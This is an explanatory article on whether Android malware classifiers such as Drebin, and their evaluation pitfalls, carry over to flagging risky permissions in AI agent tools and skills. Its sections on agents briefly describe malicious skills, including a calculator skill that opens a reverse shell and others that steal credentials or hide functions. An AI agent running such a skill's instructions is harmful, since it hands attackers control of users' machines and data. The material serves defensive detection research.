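# Android malware classifiers as a model for flagging risky tool permissions in AI agents

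## What do app permissions and agent tools have in common?

An Android malware classifier is a program that estimates whether an app for Google's mobile operating system is harmful. Many base this estimate on the permissions an app requests, which are kinds of access to the phone, and on the system functions its code calls. Drebin, a well-known classifier from 2014, adds up a learned weight for each of these features. AI agents, programs in which a language model acts on a user's behalf, now load add-ons from strangers too, and the people who run them want to know which add-ons are dangerous and which simply have too much access. The Android methods can help only if an agent's tools have something like an app's permissions. They do, but the resemblance is weaker than the shared vocabulary suggests.

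### Permissions on Android

An Android app comes as a single package that includes a manifest, a file in which the developer lists the app's components and the permissions it requests. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026) reproduces part of WhatsApp's manifest, with entries for reading the phone's state, using the camera and accessing the internet. These entries are declared permissions. An app's used permissions are those its code or behaviour actually requires, and the two lists may differ.

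Android enforces the manifest. It gives each app its own user identity and runs it in a separate process, apart from other apps and their data. An app reaches anything outside by calling functions in Android's application programming interface (API), and the functions that touch protected resources require permissions. For example, sendTextMessage() takes a phone number and a text and sends a message. If the app lacks the matching permission, the call fails with an error. Calls that reach protected data or powerful functions in this way are called sensitive API calls.

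Android has changed when users decide on an app's permissions. Up to Android 5.1, the installer showed the app's whole list, and the user had to accept all of it or go without the app. Users could not revoke a permission later. With version 6.0, as the Android Open Source Project explains, Android moved "dangerous" permissions, such as access to contacts or the microphone, from installation to run time. The app now has to ask while it is running, and the user can refuse, or revoke the permission afterwards. According to Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, the system still grants "normal" permissions automatically at installation because they carry very little risk. Internet access is a normal permission, so a calculator app can go online without asking the user.

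With run-time prompts, an app must still declare in its manifest every permission it might request. According to Android Developers, this helps stores and users see what to expect. It also helps a classifier, because the list uses a fixed vocabulary and can be inspected before anyone runs the app.

### Agents, tools, servers and skills

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." In its running example, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The agent's runtime, an ordinary program wrapped around the language model, assembles a prompt from the request, stored memory and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a call to a weather service. The runtime executes the call and appends the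 result to the text that the model reads. The model then chooses the next step, with no sequence of calls written in advance, until the job is done or the agent reaches its step limit.

A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, sending an email or running a shell command. Many tools come from programs called MCP servers, which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside software. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) gives the example of an airline booking system whose server offers tools for searching flights, choosing seats, reserving and paying. Under the MCP specification, each tool has a name and a schema of the inputs it accepts, usually with a description in plain language. The model picks which tool to call. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human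 be able to deny a call.

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, whose header gives the skill's name and a description of what it does and when to use it. The agent reads the headers of all its skills at startup and opens the full instructions only when a task seems to need them. The instructions describe how to reach a goal, but the model decides at run time which tools to use, so the same skill can lead to different tool calls on different runs. Pirch and colleagues therefore warn against thinking of a skill as a fixed workflow. Any scripts in the folder, however, are ordinary programs.

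The privileges of agent tools differ a good deal from those of Android apps. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, report that installing a skill typically gives it the user's full local privileges, with little scrutiny. An MCP server on the user's own machine has the same privileges as the application that launches it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* illustrates the danger with a startup command that uploads the user's private login key to a stranger's website, and recommends running local servers in a sandbox with minimal default access. A remote MCP server runs on somebody else's computer, so it can't reach the user's files in the same direct way. It works with whatever the agent sends it and with access tokens for the user's accounts. Those tokens carry scopes, which limit what the holder may do, and the guide advises starting with a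 minimal set. Scopes are probably the closest agent equivalent to Android permissions, since a separate system can refuse a request that exceeds them.

Declarations are much looser for agent tools than for Android apps. A skill's header may include a free-text compatibility note, such as a need for internet access. It may also include an experimental list of tools that can run without asking the user, which is more like skipping a permission prompt than limiting what the skill can do. MCP tools can carry four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with an open-ended set of external parties. According to the protocol's own blog, many servers ship without these hints, and a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients must therefore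 treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. An Android call that needs a permission fails if the app's manifest omits it, but an MCP tool works the same even if its hints are missing or false. The hints therefore do nothing to prevent under-declaration, where a tool can do more than it declares.

Pirch and colleagues want agents to handle permissions more like Android does. Skills would declare the access they need, users would approve it, and the runtime would check every tool call against the approval. A weather skill would then have no access to private email. Of the four agents they examined, IronClaw partly did this, with four coarse permissions for sandboxed tools, but they found fine-grained control uncommon. They also expect that, as on Android, people who see too many prompts will start approving everything.

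### What the stores check

Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes in its official store, Google Play, and keeps checking them afterward. Human reviewers work alongside AI models. Google says it stopped over 1.75 million policy-violating apps from reaching the store in 2025 and prevented over 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data. A separate scanner, Google Play Protect, also covers apps from other sources.

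Skill marketplaces do less, and some do nothing. ClawHub serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent first released in November 2025. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), it has sent every skill to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, since February 2026. OpenClaw says VirusTotal first looks up the package's digital fingerprint. If there is no earlier analysis, a language model reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what they do. Skills judged benign are approved automatically, suspicious ones stay available with a warning, and malicious ones cannot be downloaded. The scan repeats daily. A skill that uses ordinary English to get an agent to do harm matches no virus signature, and OpenClaw tells users that a clean scan does not make a skill safe. It mentions human review only for publishers who think their skill was misclassified.

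Liu and colleagues gathered their 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two other sites, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which index public code repositories and don't vet what they list. The official MCP registry was hardly stricter when Errico and colleagues looked at it in 2025. To list a server there, publishers had to prove they owned a code repository or a web domain, but nobody reviewed the code or scanned it for malware. A detector for skills or MCP servers may therefore be the only check an item gets, whereas a detector for Google Play adds one more to thousands of existing checks.

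### Malice, over-privilege and anomaly

"Risky" can mean at least three things here, and a detector built for one of them may be useless for another.

Liu and colleagues count a skill as malicious if it shows at least one of six kinds of behaviour, including stealing credentials, running code from elsewhere and hiding undocumented functions, and if the implementation points to deliberate abuse rather than a bug. The condition about intent matters because one of the six categories is going beyond the permissions that the stated function needs, which a careless author could do by accident. Reviewers have to infer intent from what the code does and what its author concealed.

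An app or agent is over-privileged when it has more access than its function or task needs. This can happen without ill intent, such as when an Android developer adds a third-party library to an app and also takes on the permissions that library requires.

An anomaly is access that is unusual for a given kind of tool. To find one, a detector must compare the tool with a group of similar tools, so the result depends on which tools are in that group.

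One of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues describe had the name math-calculator. Its description promised arithmetic. Its script opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker's computer can send commands to the user's machine. That skill was malicious, had far more access than arithmetic needs, and looked nothing like a normal calculator, so a detector for any of the three had a chance of catching it. But it is easy to imagine other calculators that can open network connections and fit only one of the descriptions:

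- A calculator that also converts currencies downloads the day's exchange rates. It needs the network and its author means well, but few other calculators go online. It is an anomaly and nothing more.
- Suppose most calculator skills in some marketplace descend from one template, and the template includes a network component that plain arithmetic never uses. Each of them is over-privileged. None is unusual, and none is malicious.
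- A currency converter, in a category full of currency converters, fetches rates as all the others do and then shades them in favour of a dealer who pays its author. This one is malicious, with access that is both necessary and ordinary. No inspection of its permissions will give it away.

A sensible marketplace would delete the dishonest converter, ask the template's maintainer to remove the network component, and leave the unusual calculator alone after someone had reviewed it.

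### How detectors look, and how to score them

Static analysis means inspecting a program or package without running it. Solanki and colleagues point out that it can cover hundreds of thousands of apps and examine paths through the code that a test run might never take. However, it can only suggest that harmful behavior is likely, and an author can hinder it by scrambling the code or loading part of it later. Sandbox execution means running the package in an isolated environment and recording what it does. The record shows real events, but only those the test triggered, and sandboxing takes far more effort per item than static analysis.

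Liu and colleagues used both. They searched all 98,380 skills for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to help with the written instructions, and found matches in 4,287. They ran each of these in a container for up to 60 seconds, with fake keys as bait, and logged its network traffic, system calls and file access. Two of the researchers then reviewed by hand the 762 skills with suspicious logs and confirmed 157 as malicious.

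Scoring a detector takes four numbers, which are easiest to see with invented counts. Say that a detector examines 1,000 skills, 50 of them malicious:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Benign | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of malicious items that the detector flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, here 45 of 64, or about 70%. The base rate is the share of all items that are malicious, here 5%. If the base rate falls, precision falls too, even if the detection and false-positive rates stay the same.

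Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for these measures. The detector in the table is 97.6% accurate, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate.

Real counts are rarely this complete, because the detection rate depends on the malicious items that the detector missed, and someone has to find those. Liu and colleagues classed the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern as likely benign, so their 157 confirmed cases, about 0.16% of the collection, are a minimum. The choice of labels matters as much as the counts. If the rows of the table separate malicious skills from benign ones, an anomaly detector that flags the benign currency calculator scores a false positive, even though the calculator is the kind of anomaly it was designed to detect.

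## How does Drebin turn an app into a malware score?

Drebin uses only static analysis. It lists the features it finds in an app's manifest and code, adds up their learned weights, and classes the app as malware if the total exceeds a threshold. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) wanted a check fast enough to run on a phone whenever its owner downloaded an app, which explains much of the design. Learning the weights is slow, so it happens on a separate computer. The phone receives only the finished weights, about 280 kilobytes, and takes ten seconds on average to check an app.

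### The eight feature sets

Android apps come as compiled code. Drebin disassembles this code, which means translating it back into a readable list of instructions, and picks out the function calls and text strings. It takes four sets of features from the manifest and four from the disassembled code:

| Source | Feature set | Example | What the example is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Hardware components | android.hardware.telephony | The phone's calling and texting hardware |
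| Manifest | Requested permissions | SEND_SMS | Permission to send text messages |
| Manifest | App components | com.rjblackbox.swl.SMSForwarder | A part of an app from the SmsWatcher malware family |
| Manifest | Filtered intents | BOOT_COMPLETED | A system message that the phone has started up |
| Code | Restricted API calls | sendTextMessage() | A call that fails without SEND_SMS |
| Code | Used permissions | SEND_SMS | A permission that the app requests and its code needs |
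| Code | Suspicious API calls | getDeviceId() | A call that reads the phone's identification number |
| Code | Network addresses | lebar.gicp.net | The server that controls the GoldDream malware |

App components are the parts of an app, such as a screen or a background service, and the developer chooses their names. Intents are messages that components and apps exchange, and filtered intents are the ones an app asks to receive. Malware often listens for the BOOT_COMPLETED intent so it can start running as soon as the phone restarts.

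Restricted calls are the ones Android guards with a permission. Arp and colleagues selected the suspicious calls from those that appear often in malware. These calls read sensitive data, use the network, handle text messages, run external commands or help to hide code. In *Efficient and Explainable Detection of Mobile Malware with Machine Learning*, Arp (2019) advises updating this list regularly as malware changes. To find the used permissions, Drebin looks up which permission each restricted call needs and records it if the app has also requested it. The term "used permissions" usually also covers permissions that the code needs but the manifest omits, which Drebin leaves out.

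Drebin's feature sets overlap considerably. An app that sends text messages can have five features for that one ability: the telephony hardware, the requested permission, the restricted API call, the used permission and the suspicious API call.

Drebin's feature categories also differ greatly in size. Android has a limited number of permissions, but developers can invent as many component names and contact as many network addresses as they like. Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, rebuilt the classifier and applied it to a close copy of the original collection of apps. Of the 389,957 features they extracted, 347,007 (89%) were component names or network addresses. These can identify a known piece of malware precisely, but a developer can change most of them without changing what the app does.

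### A vector of zeros and ones

A learning algorithm takes numbers as input, so Drebin gives every distinct feature its own position in a long vector. Arp and colleagues found roughly 545,000 distinct features in their collection of about 129,000 apps. An app's vector has a 1 for each feature the app contains and a 0 everywhere else. A prefix marks which set a feature belongs to, so SEND_SMS has one position as a requested permission and another as a used permission.

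In symbols, let S be the set of all features. Drebin turns an app x into a vector φ(x) with one entry, I(x, s), for each feature s in S:

I(x, s) = 1 if app x contains feature s, and 0 otherwise.

An app that sends texts to premium-rate numbers would have a 1 in the entries for the telephony hardware and for SEND_SMS. It might well have a 0 in the entry for DELETE_PACKAGES, the permission to remove other apps.

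Each app's vector has 545,000 entries, one per feature. An app contains only a tiny fraction of these features, so almost every entry is zero. Drebin stores only the list of features that are present, called a sparse representation, which keeps the vector small enough for a phone from 2014.

The vector does not record how often a call appears in the code, what comes before it, or whether anything ever triggers it. An app that sends a text when its user presses a button could have the same vector as one that sends a hundred texts overnight, and the two would get the same score whatever the weights.

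### Learning the weights

Drebin is trained on labelled apps. Arp and colleagues submitted each app to VirusTotal and labelled it malicious if at least two of ten antivirus scanners flagged it. After removing adware, which they regarded as a grey area, they had 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps.

Drebin's learning method is a linear support vector machine (SVM). With only two features, every app would be at one of the four corners of a square, and the SVM would look for a straight line with the malicious apps on one side and the benign apps on the other. With three features, the apps would be at the corners of a cube, and a flat sheet would replace the line. With 545,000 features, the arithmetic is the same, and the dividing surface is called a hyperplane.

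The equation w·φ(x) + b = 0 defines the hyperplane. Here w is a list of weights, one per feature, and w·φ(x) is the sum of the entries in the app's vector, each multiplied by its weight. The bias, b, shifts the hyperplane. An app is on the malicious side if w·φ(x) + b is positive.

If one hyperplane separates the two groups, usually many do. The SVM chooses the one with the maximum margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest apps on either side. A new app that differs a little from the known ones is then less likely to land on the wrong side. The distance from an app to the hyperplane is |w·φ(x) + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Multiplying w and b by the same number doesn't move the hyperplane, so the SVM can use a scale on which the nearest apps score exactly +1 and −1. Their distance from the hyperplane is then 1/‖w‖. The SVM therefore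 finds the widest margin by minimizing ‖w‖ while still giving every malicious app a score of at least +1 and every benign app a score of at most −1.

Real apps seldom separate that neatly, and some of the labels are wrong. The practical version of the SVM allows mistakes at a price. In the form that Arp gives, with a label y of +1 for malicious apps and −1 for benign ones, training means finding the weights that minimise

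½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y · (w·φ(x))),

where the sum runs over all the training apps. The bias is missing because Arp leaves it out of the training and sets a threshold afterwards.

The expression inside the sum is the hinge loss. A malicious app with a score of 1.3 costs nothing, because it is on the correct side and outside the margin. With a score of 0.4 it is still on the correct side but too close to the hyperplane, and it costs 0.6. With a score of −0.5 it is on the wrong side and costs 1.5. For benign apps the signs are reversed. (Some versions square the loss, which punishes large errors more heavily.)

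The first term, ½‖w‖², is the regulariser, which penalises large weights. It is important here because the collection has more than four times as many features as apps. Without the penalty, the SVM could classify a difficult malicious app correctly by giving a huge weight to a component name that occurs in no other app, which wouldn't help it classify new apps. The penalty favours weights that help with many apps. The constant C sets the balance between the two terms. Raising C makes the SVM fit the training apps more closely but allows larger weights.

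Regularisation also determines how features that occur together share their weight. Suppose two features always appear as a pair and the pair needs a total weight of 1. If one feature has all of it, the penalty is ½ · 1² = 0.5. If each has half, the penalty is ½ · (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25, so the SVM splits the weight. L1 regularisation adds up the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares. Its penalty is the same for both solutions, and in practice it tends to keep one such feature and drop the other. Arp tried both methods on a training set with 3.2 million features. The squared penalty left about 205,000 features with a weight, and L1 left about 9,100, yet the two versions detected malware about equally well. A feature can therefore have a small weight, or none, simply because another feature provides the same information.

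The final weights depend only on the training apps that lie on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of it. These apps are the support vectors that give the method its name, and they made up about a tenth of the training data in Arp's tests.

### Adding up the score

Once the weights are fixed, scoring an app is simple. The full formula multiplies every feature's weight by the app's 0 or 1 for that feature:

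f(x) = Σ I(x, s) · wₛ, over all features s in S.

Wherever the app lacks a feature, I(x, s) is 0 and the product vanishes. Wherever the app has it, I(x, s) is 1 and the product is just the weight. What remains is

f(x) = Σ wₛ, over the features s that app x contains.

Drebin flags the app if its score f(x) is greater than a threshold t. A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more benign apps. Arp and colleagues chose a threshold that flags about 1% of benign apps.

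FakeInstaller, the largest malware family in their collection, shows how the sum builds up. Its members hid inside altered copies of popular apps and, during installation, sent expensive text messages to premium-rate services that the malware's creators owned. Arp and colleagues identified the features that contributed most to the detection of each sample and averaged the results over the family:

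| Feature | Feature set | Average weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| sendSMS | Suspicious API calls | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| SEND_SMS | Requested permissions | 0.84 | 1.96 |
| android.hardware.telephony | Hardware components | 0.57 | 2.53 |
| sendTextMessage | Restricted API calls | 0.52 | 3.05 |
| READ_PHONE_STATE | Requested permissions | 0.50 | 3.55 |

The first four features all concern text messages, and together they account for 3.05 of the 3.55. One of them, the telephony entry, appears in the manifest automatically when an app requests permission to use texts, so it isn't a separate choice by the developer. In effect, the classifier counts what it has learned is a strong sign of malware, sending texts, four times.

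The 3.55 adds up family averages for only the top five features, so it is not the score of any actual app. A real sample has many other features, some of which raise the total and some of which lower it. The weights are also specific to one trained model. When Arp later trained a new implementation, the top weights for FakeInstaller were 0.80 for the SEND_SMS permission, 0.25 for sendTextMessage() and 0.14 for READ_PHONE_STATE, and the telephony hardware was no longer in the top ten. A weight of 0.5 means little without the other weights and the threshold.

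### Features that lower the score

Melis, Maiorca and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection*, trained Drebin's linear SVM on 60,000 apps and published the contributions of individual features, including the negative ones. The table below shows the eight most influential features in one of their examples, a benign app that the SVM mistook for malware. Each contribution is a percentage of the sum of the absolute weights of the app's features, and a minus sign marks a feature that made the app look more benign.

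| Feature | Contribution | Found in benign apps | Found in malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEND_SMS (requested) | +26.9% | 3.2% | 53.9% |
| LAUNCHER (filtered intent) | −15.4% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| SEND_SMS (used) | +9.4% | 3.1% | 44.8% |
| GET_ACCOUNTS (requested) | +8.6% | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| code.google.com | +6.4% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| printStackTrace() | +6.1% | 49.8% | 66.9% |
| READ_CONTACTS (requested) | −4.6% | 7.3% | 23.8% |
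| INTERNET (requested) | +4.3% | 83.3% | 96.3% |

As expected, permission to send texts raises the score sharply, because it is rare in benign apps and present in over half of the malware. Some other weights are odd. A routine function for reporting errors also raises the score. Permission to read the user's contacts lowers it, even though that permission is three times as common in malware as in benign apps.

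The SVM fits all the weights together, so each one depends on the rest. Perhaps malicious apps that read contacts already have enough other features that raise their scores, and the negative weight mainly corrects the scores of benign apps. In a sample of Plankton, another malware family, the call getNetworkOperator() raised the score and the nearly identical getNetworkOperatorName() lowered it. Both calls are more than five times as common in malware as in benign apps, so neither weight measures how suspicious the call is on its own.

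LAUNCHER, which marks the part of an app that opens when the user taps its icon, is different because nearly every app has it. Subtracting the same amount from nearly every app's score has much the same effect as raising the threshold. The few apps without an icon to tap don't get the deduction, so they look more suspicious.

Drebin's false alarms and missed malware both result from adding up the weights of an app's features. Arp and colleagues report that most of their false alarms were benign apps that use text messages and sensitive data and show "very little benign behavior" to offset them. Drebin made the opposite error with the Gappusin family. Its samples often contained recognisable features, including the address of their server, but they mainly downloaded other malicious apps and did little harm themselves. They had too few suspicious features to score as malware, so Drebin classified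 them as benign.

### From weights to sentences

Because the score is a sum, Drebin can report which features raised it most. While adding up the weights, it keeps a short list of the features with the largest weights on the malicious side. It then inserts each one into a sentence template for its feature set. A network address, for example, goes into "Communication with host %s", where the host's name replaces %s. The telephony feature from the FakeInstaller example becomes "App uses hardware feature telephony." Arp and colleagues wrote individual descriptions for features that are frequent in malware, such as SEND_SMS.

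The Drebin paper illustrates the result with a sample of GoldDream, which spies on calls and text messages. The app requests 16 permissions at installation, a list many people would not read. Drebin's screen instead shows that the app communicates with an external server and sends text messages, along with a score for how certain the verdict is. The user can then decide whether an app of this kind should do those things.

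Drebin's explanation describes exactly how it calculates the score. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) points out that the relevance values Drebin reports are its weights. To explain a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, Melis and colleagues had to train a different kind of model to imitate it and explain that model instead.

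Even so, the sentences shown to the user leave out whatever lowered the score and do not show how much of the total the listed features account for. The ten most influential features carry about 88% of all the weight, ignoring signs, in the benign app above but about 21% in the Plankton sample, where a short list would omit most of what decided the verdict. This may partly explain why Daoudi and colleagues concluded that Drebin's explanations do not reflect how much the features contribute to a prediction. They also found that the explanations often differ between samples of the same malware family.

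A large weight also doesn't show that a feature is related to harm. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes an experiment with Drebin's features in which all the benign apps came from Google Play and all the malware came from Chinese app stores. The address play.google.com became one of the five strongest signs that an app was benign, because the classifier had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) reports that a neural network trained on the same kind of features used the touchscreen, the LAUNCHER intent and the INTERNET permission as signs of a benign app, although all three are also common in malware.

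The features on the malicious side make more sense. Arp looked at 15 malware families known to abuse text messages and found that SEND_SMS ranked first in 11 of them and second in the other four. Ransomware locks people out of their phones and demands payment. In five of six ransomware families, the top five features included the permission to draw over other apps, which the malware uses to cover the screen. The sixth, SimpleLocker, encrypts the user's files, but none of its top ten features related to encryption. Its top feature was a request for administrator rights. Drebin's explanation for SimpleLocker would therefore give the user a fair reason to worry but leave out the main one, which is the encryption.

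For a specialist, even an obscure feature can be a useful lead. One of the top features for the DroidKungFu family is getNetworkInfo(), which checks whether the phone is online. Arp searched the code of newer variants for that call and through it found the routine that decrypts and installs a second, hidden app. An ordinary user would have learned nothing from seeing the same feature, and Arp accepts that understanding the features often requires expert knowledge.

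Drebin's explanation identifies access that deserves a second look. Whether that access is reasonable depends on what the app is supposed to do, which is not among Drebin's features and can't be determined from them. For example, Drebin could produce the same accurate sentence about sending texts for a legitimate messaging app and for a member of the FakeInstaller malware family.

### Learned weights and hand-written rules

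Arp and colleagues would ideally have used logical rules instead of a sum. A rule might class an app as malware if it has two particular features but lacks a third. They used the SVM because such rules are hard to derive automatically from real data.

Kirin, a detector from 2009, uses rules written by people. It checks the permissions an app requests against patterns that its designers considered dangerous. For example, a rule might reject any app with permission to record sound, go online and start when the phone does. Anyone can read such a rule, dispute it and see why it rejected an app. But somebody has to think of each dangerous combination first, and Kirin checks only some of the requested permissions and none of the code. In tests by Arp and colleagues, it caught far less malware than Drebin at the same rate of false alarms.

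Drebin can use thousands of weak hints that nobody would bother to write a rule about, such as the name of a background service that several variants of a malware family share. But a permission adds the same amount to the sum whatever other features the app has, while a rule can count it only when certain other features are present. Drebin also needs a large, representative collection of labelled malware. Someone who understands a new kind of attack can write a rule against it before the first sample appears, whereas Drebin needs examples first.

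## How accurate was Drebin, and does the accuracy last?

In its original evaluation, published in 2014, Drebin detected 94% of malware and raised false alarms on 1% of benign apps. Its training and test apps came from the same two years. Researchers who later trained it only on apps older than the test apps measured much lower detection rates, which tend to fall further as the model ages.

### The 2014 evaluation

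Arp and colleagues collected their apps between August 2010 and October 2012. Nearly three-quarters came from Google Play, and most of the others came from Chinese and Russian app stores. The researchers trained Drebin on a random two-thirds of the roughly 129,000 labelled apps and tested it on the rest. They did this ten times with new random splits and averaged the results.

Arp and his colleagues compared Drebin with three detectors that look only at the permissions an app requests. Kirin uses hand-written rules, RCP looks for sensitive permissions that benign apps rarely request, and the third is an SVM, like Drebin, but with requested permissions as its only features. At a false-positive rate of 1%, these detectors caught between 10% and 50% of the malware. The permissions-only SVM is the most informative comparison because it shares Drebin's learning method. When Arp repeated the test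 with a new implementation, that SVM detected 49% of the malware and Drebin detected 95%. The difference must come from Drebin's other features, such as API calls and network addresses.

Drebin also detected more malware than nine of the ten antivirus scanners, whose detection rates ran from 4% to 96%. This comparison is hard to interpret because the same scanners had supplied the labels. An app was labeled malicious if at least two scanners flagged it and benign otherwise, so the scanners' false-positive rates (0% to 0.3%) could hardly have been high. Drebin was allowed a rate of 1%. When Arp tightened the threshold of the new implementation to allow only 0.1%, its detection rate fell to 79%, which would put it behind four of the scanners instead of one.

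Arp and colleagues defended the 1% false-alarm rate by pointing out that the average American smartphone had 41 apps in 2012, so a typical owner might never see one. An app store would still get many false alarms if it scanned every upload.

The apps' labels changed over time. Arp sent the whole collection back to VirusTotal in late 2017, and 35,352 apps now had a flag from at least one of its scanners. Of these, 21,299 had fewer than ten flags. Some of the change probably occurred because Google Play had since banned certain advertising libraries and scanners had begun to flag apps that contained them. Arp set the doubtful apps aside, counted only those with ten or more flags as malicious, and ran the test again. Drebin detected 92% of the malware at the same false-positive rate, so the main result doesn't depend on the 2012 labels.

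### Malware from unfamiliar families

Arp and colleagues also found that Drebin detected over 90% of the samples in 19 of the 20 largest malware families. The exception was Gappusin, the family of downloaders with too few suspicious features.

Drebin had trained on examples from all of these families, however. To measure how well it detected new families, the researchers removed every sample of a family from the training data and then tested Drebin on that family. In a second run they put ten samples back, as if analysts had just discovered the family and labelled a few cases. In Arp's later figures for the 20 largest families, the average detection rate was 42% with no samples and 75% with ten. Results for individual families varied widely.

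Ten samples can make such a difference because members of a family are often the same malware packed into different apps. Sometimes a single feature is enough to identify a family. The Mecor family sends stolen data to a particular server, and Drebin identifies it partly by that server's address. Drebin missed the family when it had no samples to learn from and detected it almost perfectly with ten. But an address is easy to replace, and Drebin might have missed a version of Mecor that used a new server.

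The family test also shows how easily samples from a withheld family can leak into the training data. With the original labels, Drebin did acceptably on the Imlog family even though the researchers had supposedly withheld all of it from training. The 2017 labels assigned six more samples to Imlog, and when Arp withheld those too, the detection rate fell to zero.

### What a random split hides

A random split causes a similar leak on a much larger scale. If someone randomly splits apps from 2010 to 2012 into training and test sets, Drebin may train on malware from September 2012 and then be tested on a 2011 sample from the same family. In real use, Drebin can't train on future malware. A random split therefore measures how well it detects kinds of malware that analysts have already found and labelled, which is easier than detecting whatever comes next.

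*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this matters. The researchers took 129,728 apps from January 2014 to December 2016. About 10% were malicious, which matched their estimate for Android apps generally. They labelled an app malicious if at least four scanners flagged it and benign if none did, and left out apps flagged by one to three. They then rebuilt Drebin and tested it with the same apps arranged in different ways.

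They scored it with F1, which combines precision (P) and detection rate (R) as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only if both are high. The hypothetical detector from the first section, with 70% precision and a 90% detection rate, has an F1 of 0.79.

| Arrangement of training and test apps | Drebin's F1 |
|---|---|
| Random split across all three years | 0.91 |
| Training on newer apps, testing on older ones | 0.76 |
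| Malicious and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 |

Only the last arrangement could occur in practice. Over those two years, Drebin detected about 48% of the malware in an average month, with a precision of about 75%. The score of another detector, MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app's functions call one another, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. A neural network using Drebin's features scored 0.64 over the full two years, higher than Drebin, although Drebin's plain SVM was ahead for the first few months.

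The third row of the table has a less obvious flaw. If all the benign apps are newer than the malicious ones, a classifier can do well by learning to tell old apps from new. For example, if Android introduced a function after the malicious apps were made but before the benign ones, using that function would look like strong evidence that an app is benign.

Pendlebury and colleagues also varied the proportion of malware. Suppose the invented detector is tested on the same 50 malicious items but with 50 benign ones instead of 950. It still catches 45 of the malicious items but raises about one false alarm instead of 19. Its precision rises from 70% to 98% and its F1 from 0.79 to 0.94, though the detector hasn't changed. The effect on Drebin was large enough to hide its ageing completely. With 90% malware in both training and testing, its F1 was 0.94 even when all the training apps were older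 than the test apps.

Arp's own test over time gives a milder picture. Arp trained Drebin on all the apps from earlier years, tested it on the following year, and compared the result with a random split within that year. These are the detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Test year | Random split within the year | Training on earlier years only |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 95% | 38% |
| 2012 | 99% | 74% |
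| 2013 | 99% | 86% |
| 2014 | 100% | 87% |
| 2015 | 99% | 87% |

Drebin had two advantages here that it lacked in the other study. It got new training data every year, so it never had to classify apps from more than a year after its latest training data. Most of the malware also came from a collection limited to samples flagged by at least half of VirusTotal's scanners, which favours obvious cases. The poor result for 2011 reflects a shortage of malware to train on as well as the passage of time, because the only earlier year, 2010, supplied just 413 malicious samples.

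### How an old model performs on recent apps

Trained detectors become less accurate as malicious and benign apps change over time, a problem researchers call concept drift. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tracked it over a longer period than any earlier study, using the same kinds of features as Drebin and just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025 (excluding 2015, which had no usable data). The researchers trained a linear SVM on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a baseline test.

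| Test apps | F1 | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.95 | 95% | 4.1% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.53 | 44% | 4.7% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.42 | 30% | 1.3% |

About 37% of the apps in this collection were malicious, far more than in an app store, so the F1 scores are higher than they would be in an app store. Detection rates don't depend on that proportion, and a Drebin-style model from 2014 that nobody had updated would still have missed about 70% of later malware.

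Scores declined unevenly, dropping sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovering somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and dropping again between 2023 and 2024. The average for a period is therefore a poor guide to any one year in it. Only ten of the 1,380 malware families in the collection appeared in every year through 2024.

The false-positive rate is the most worrying column because it makes the detector look as if it was improving. Haque and colleagues suggest that the rate looks good because benign apps change less than malware. But *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a study with several of the same researchers, compared each year's apps with those of 2013 and found that the benign apps had changed more. The way Drebin scores apps may be a better explanation. A feature that wasn't in the training data has no weight, so it adds nothing to an app's score. As new features replace familiar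 ones, fewer apps of either kind score high enough to be flagged.

Kamol and colleagues also tested whether classifiers stay accurate longer with other kinds of evidence. For each of 858,859 apps, they had Drebin-style static features, a record of what the app did in a sandbox, and a map of which functions in its code call which others. They trained only on apps from 2013. With static features, a linear SVM's F1 fell from 0.90 on apps from 2014 to 0.33 on apps from 2018 to 2025. It fell from 0.77 to 0.29 with sandbox records and from 0.86 to 0.14 with function maps, so static features scored highest in both periods. The best model that combined different kinds of evidence reached only 0.48 on the later apps.

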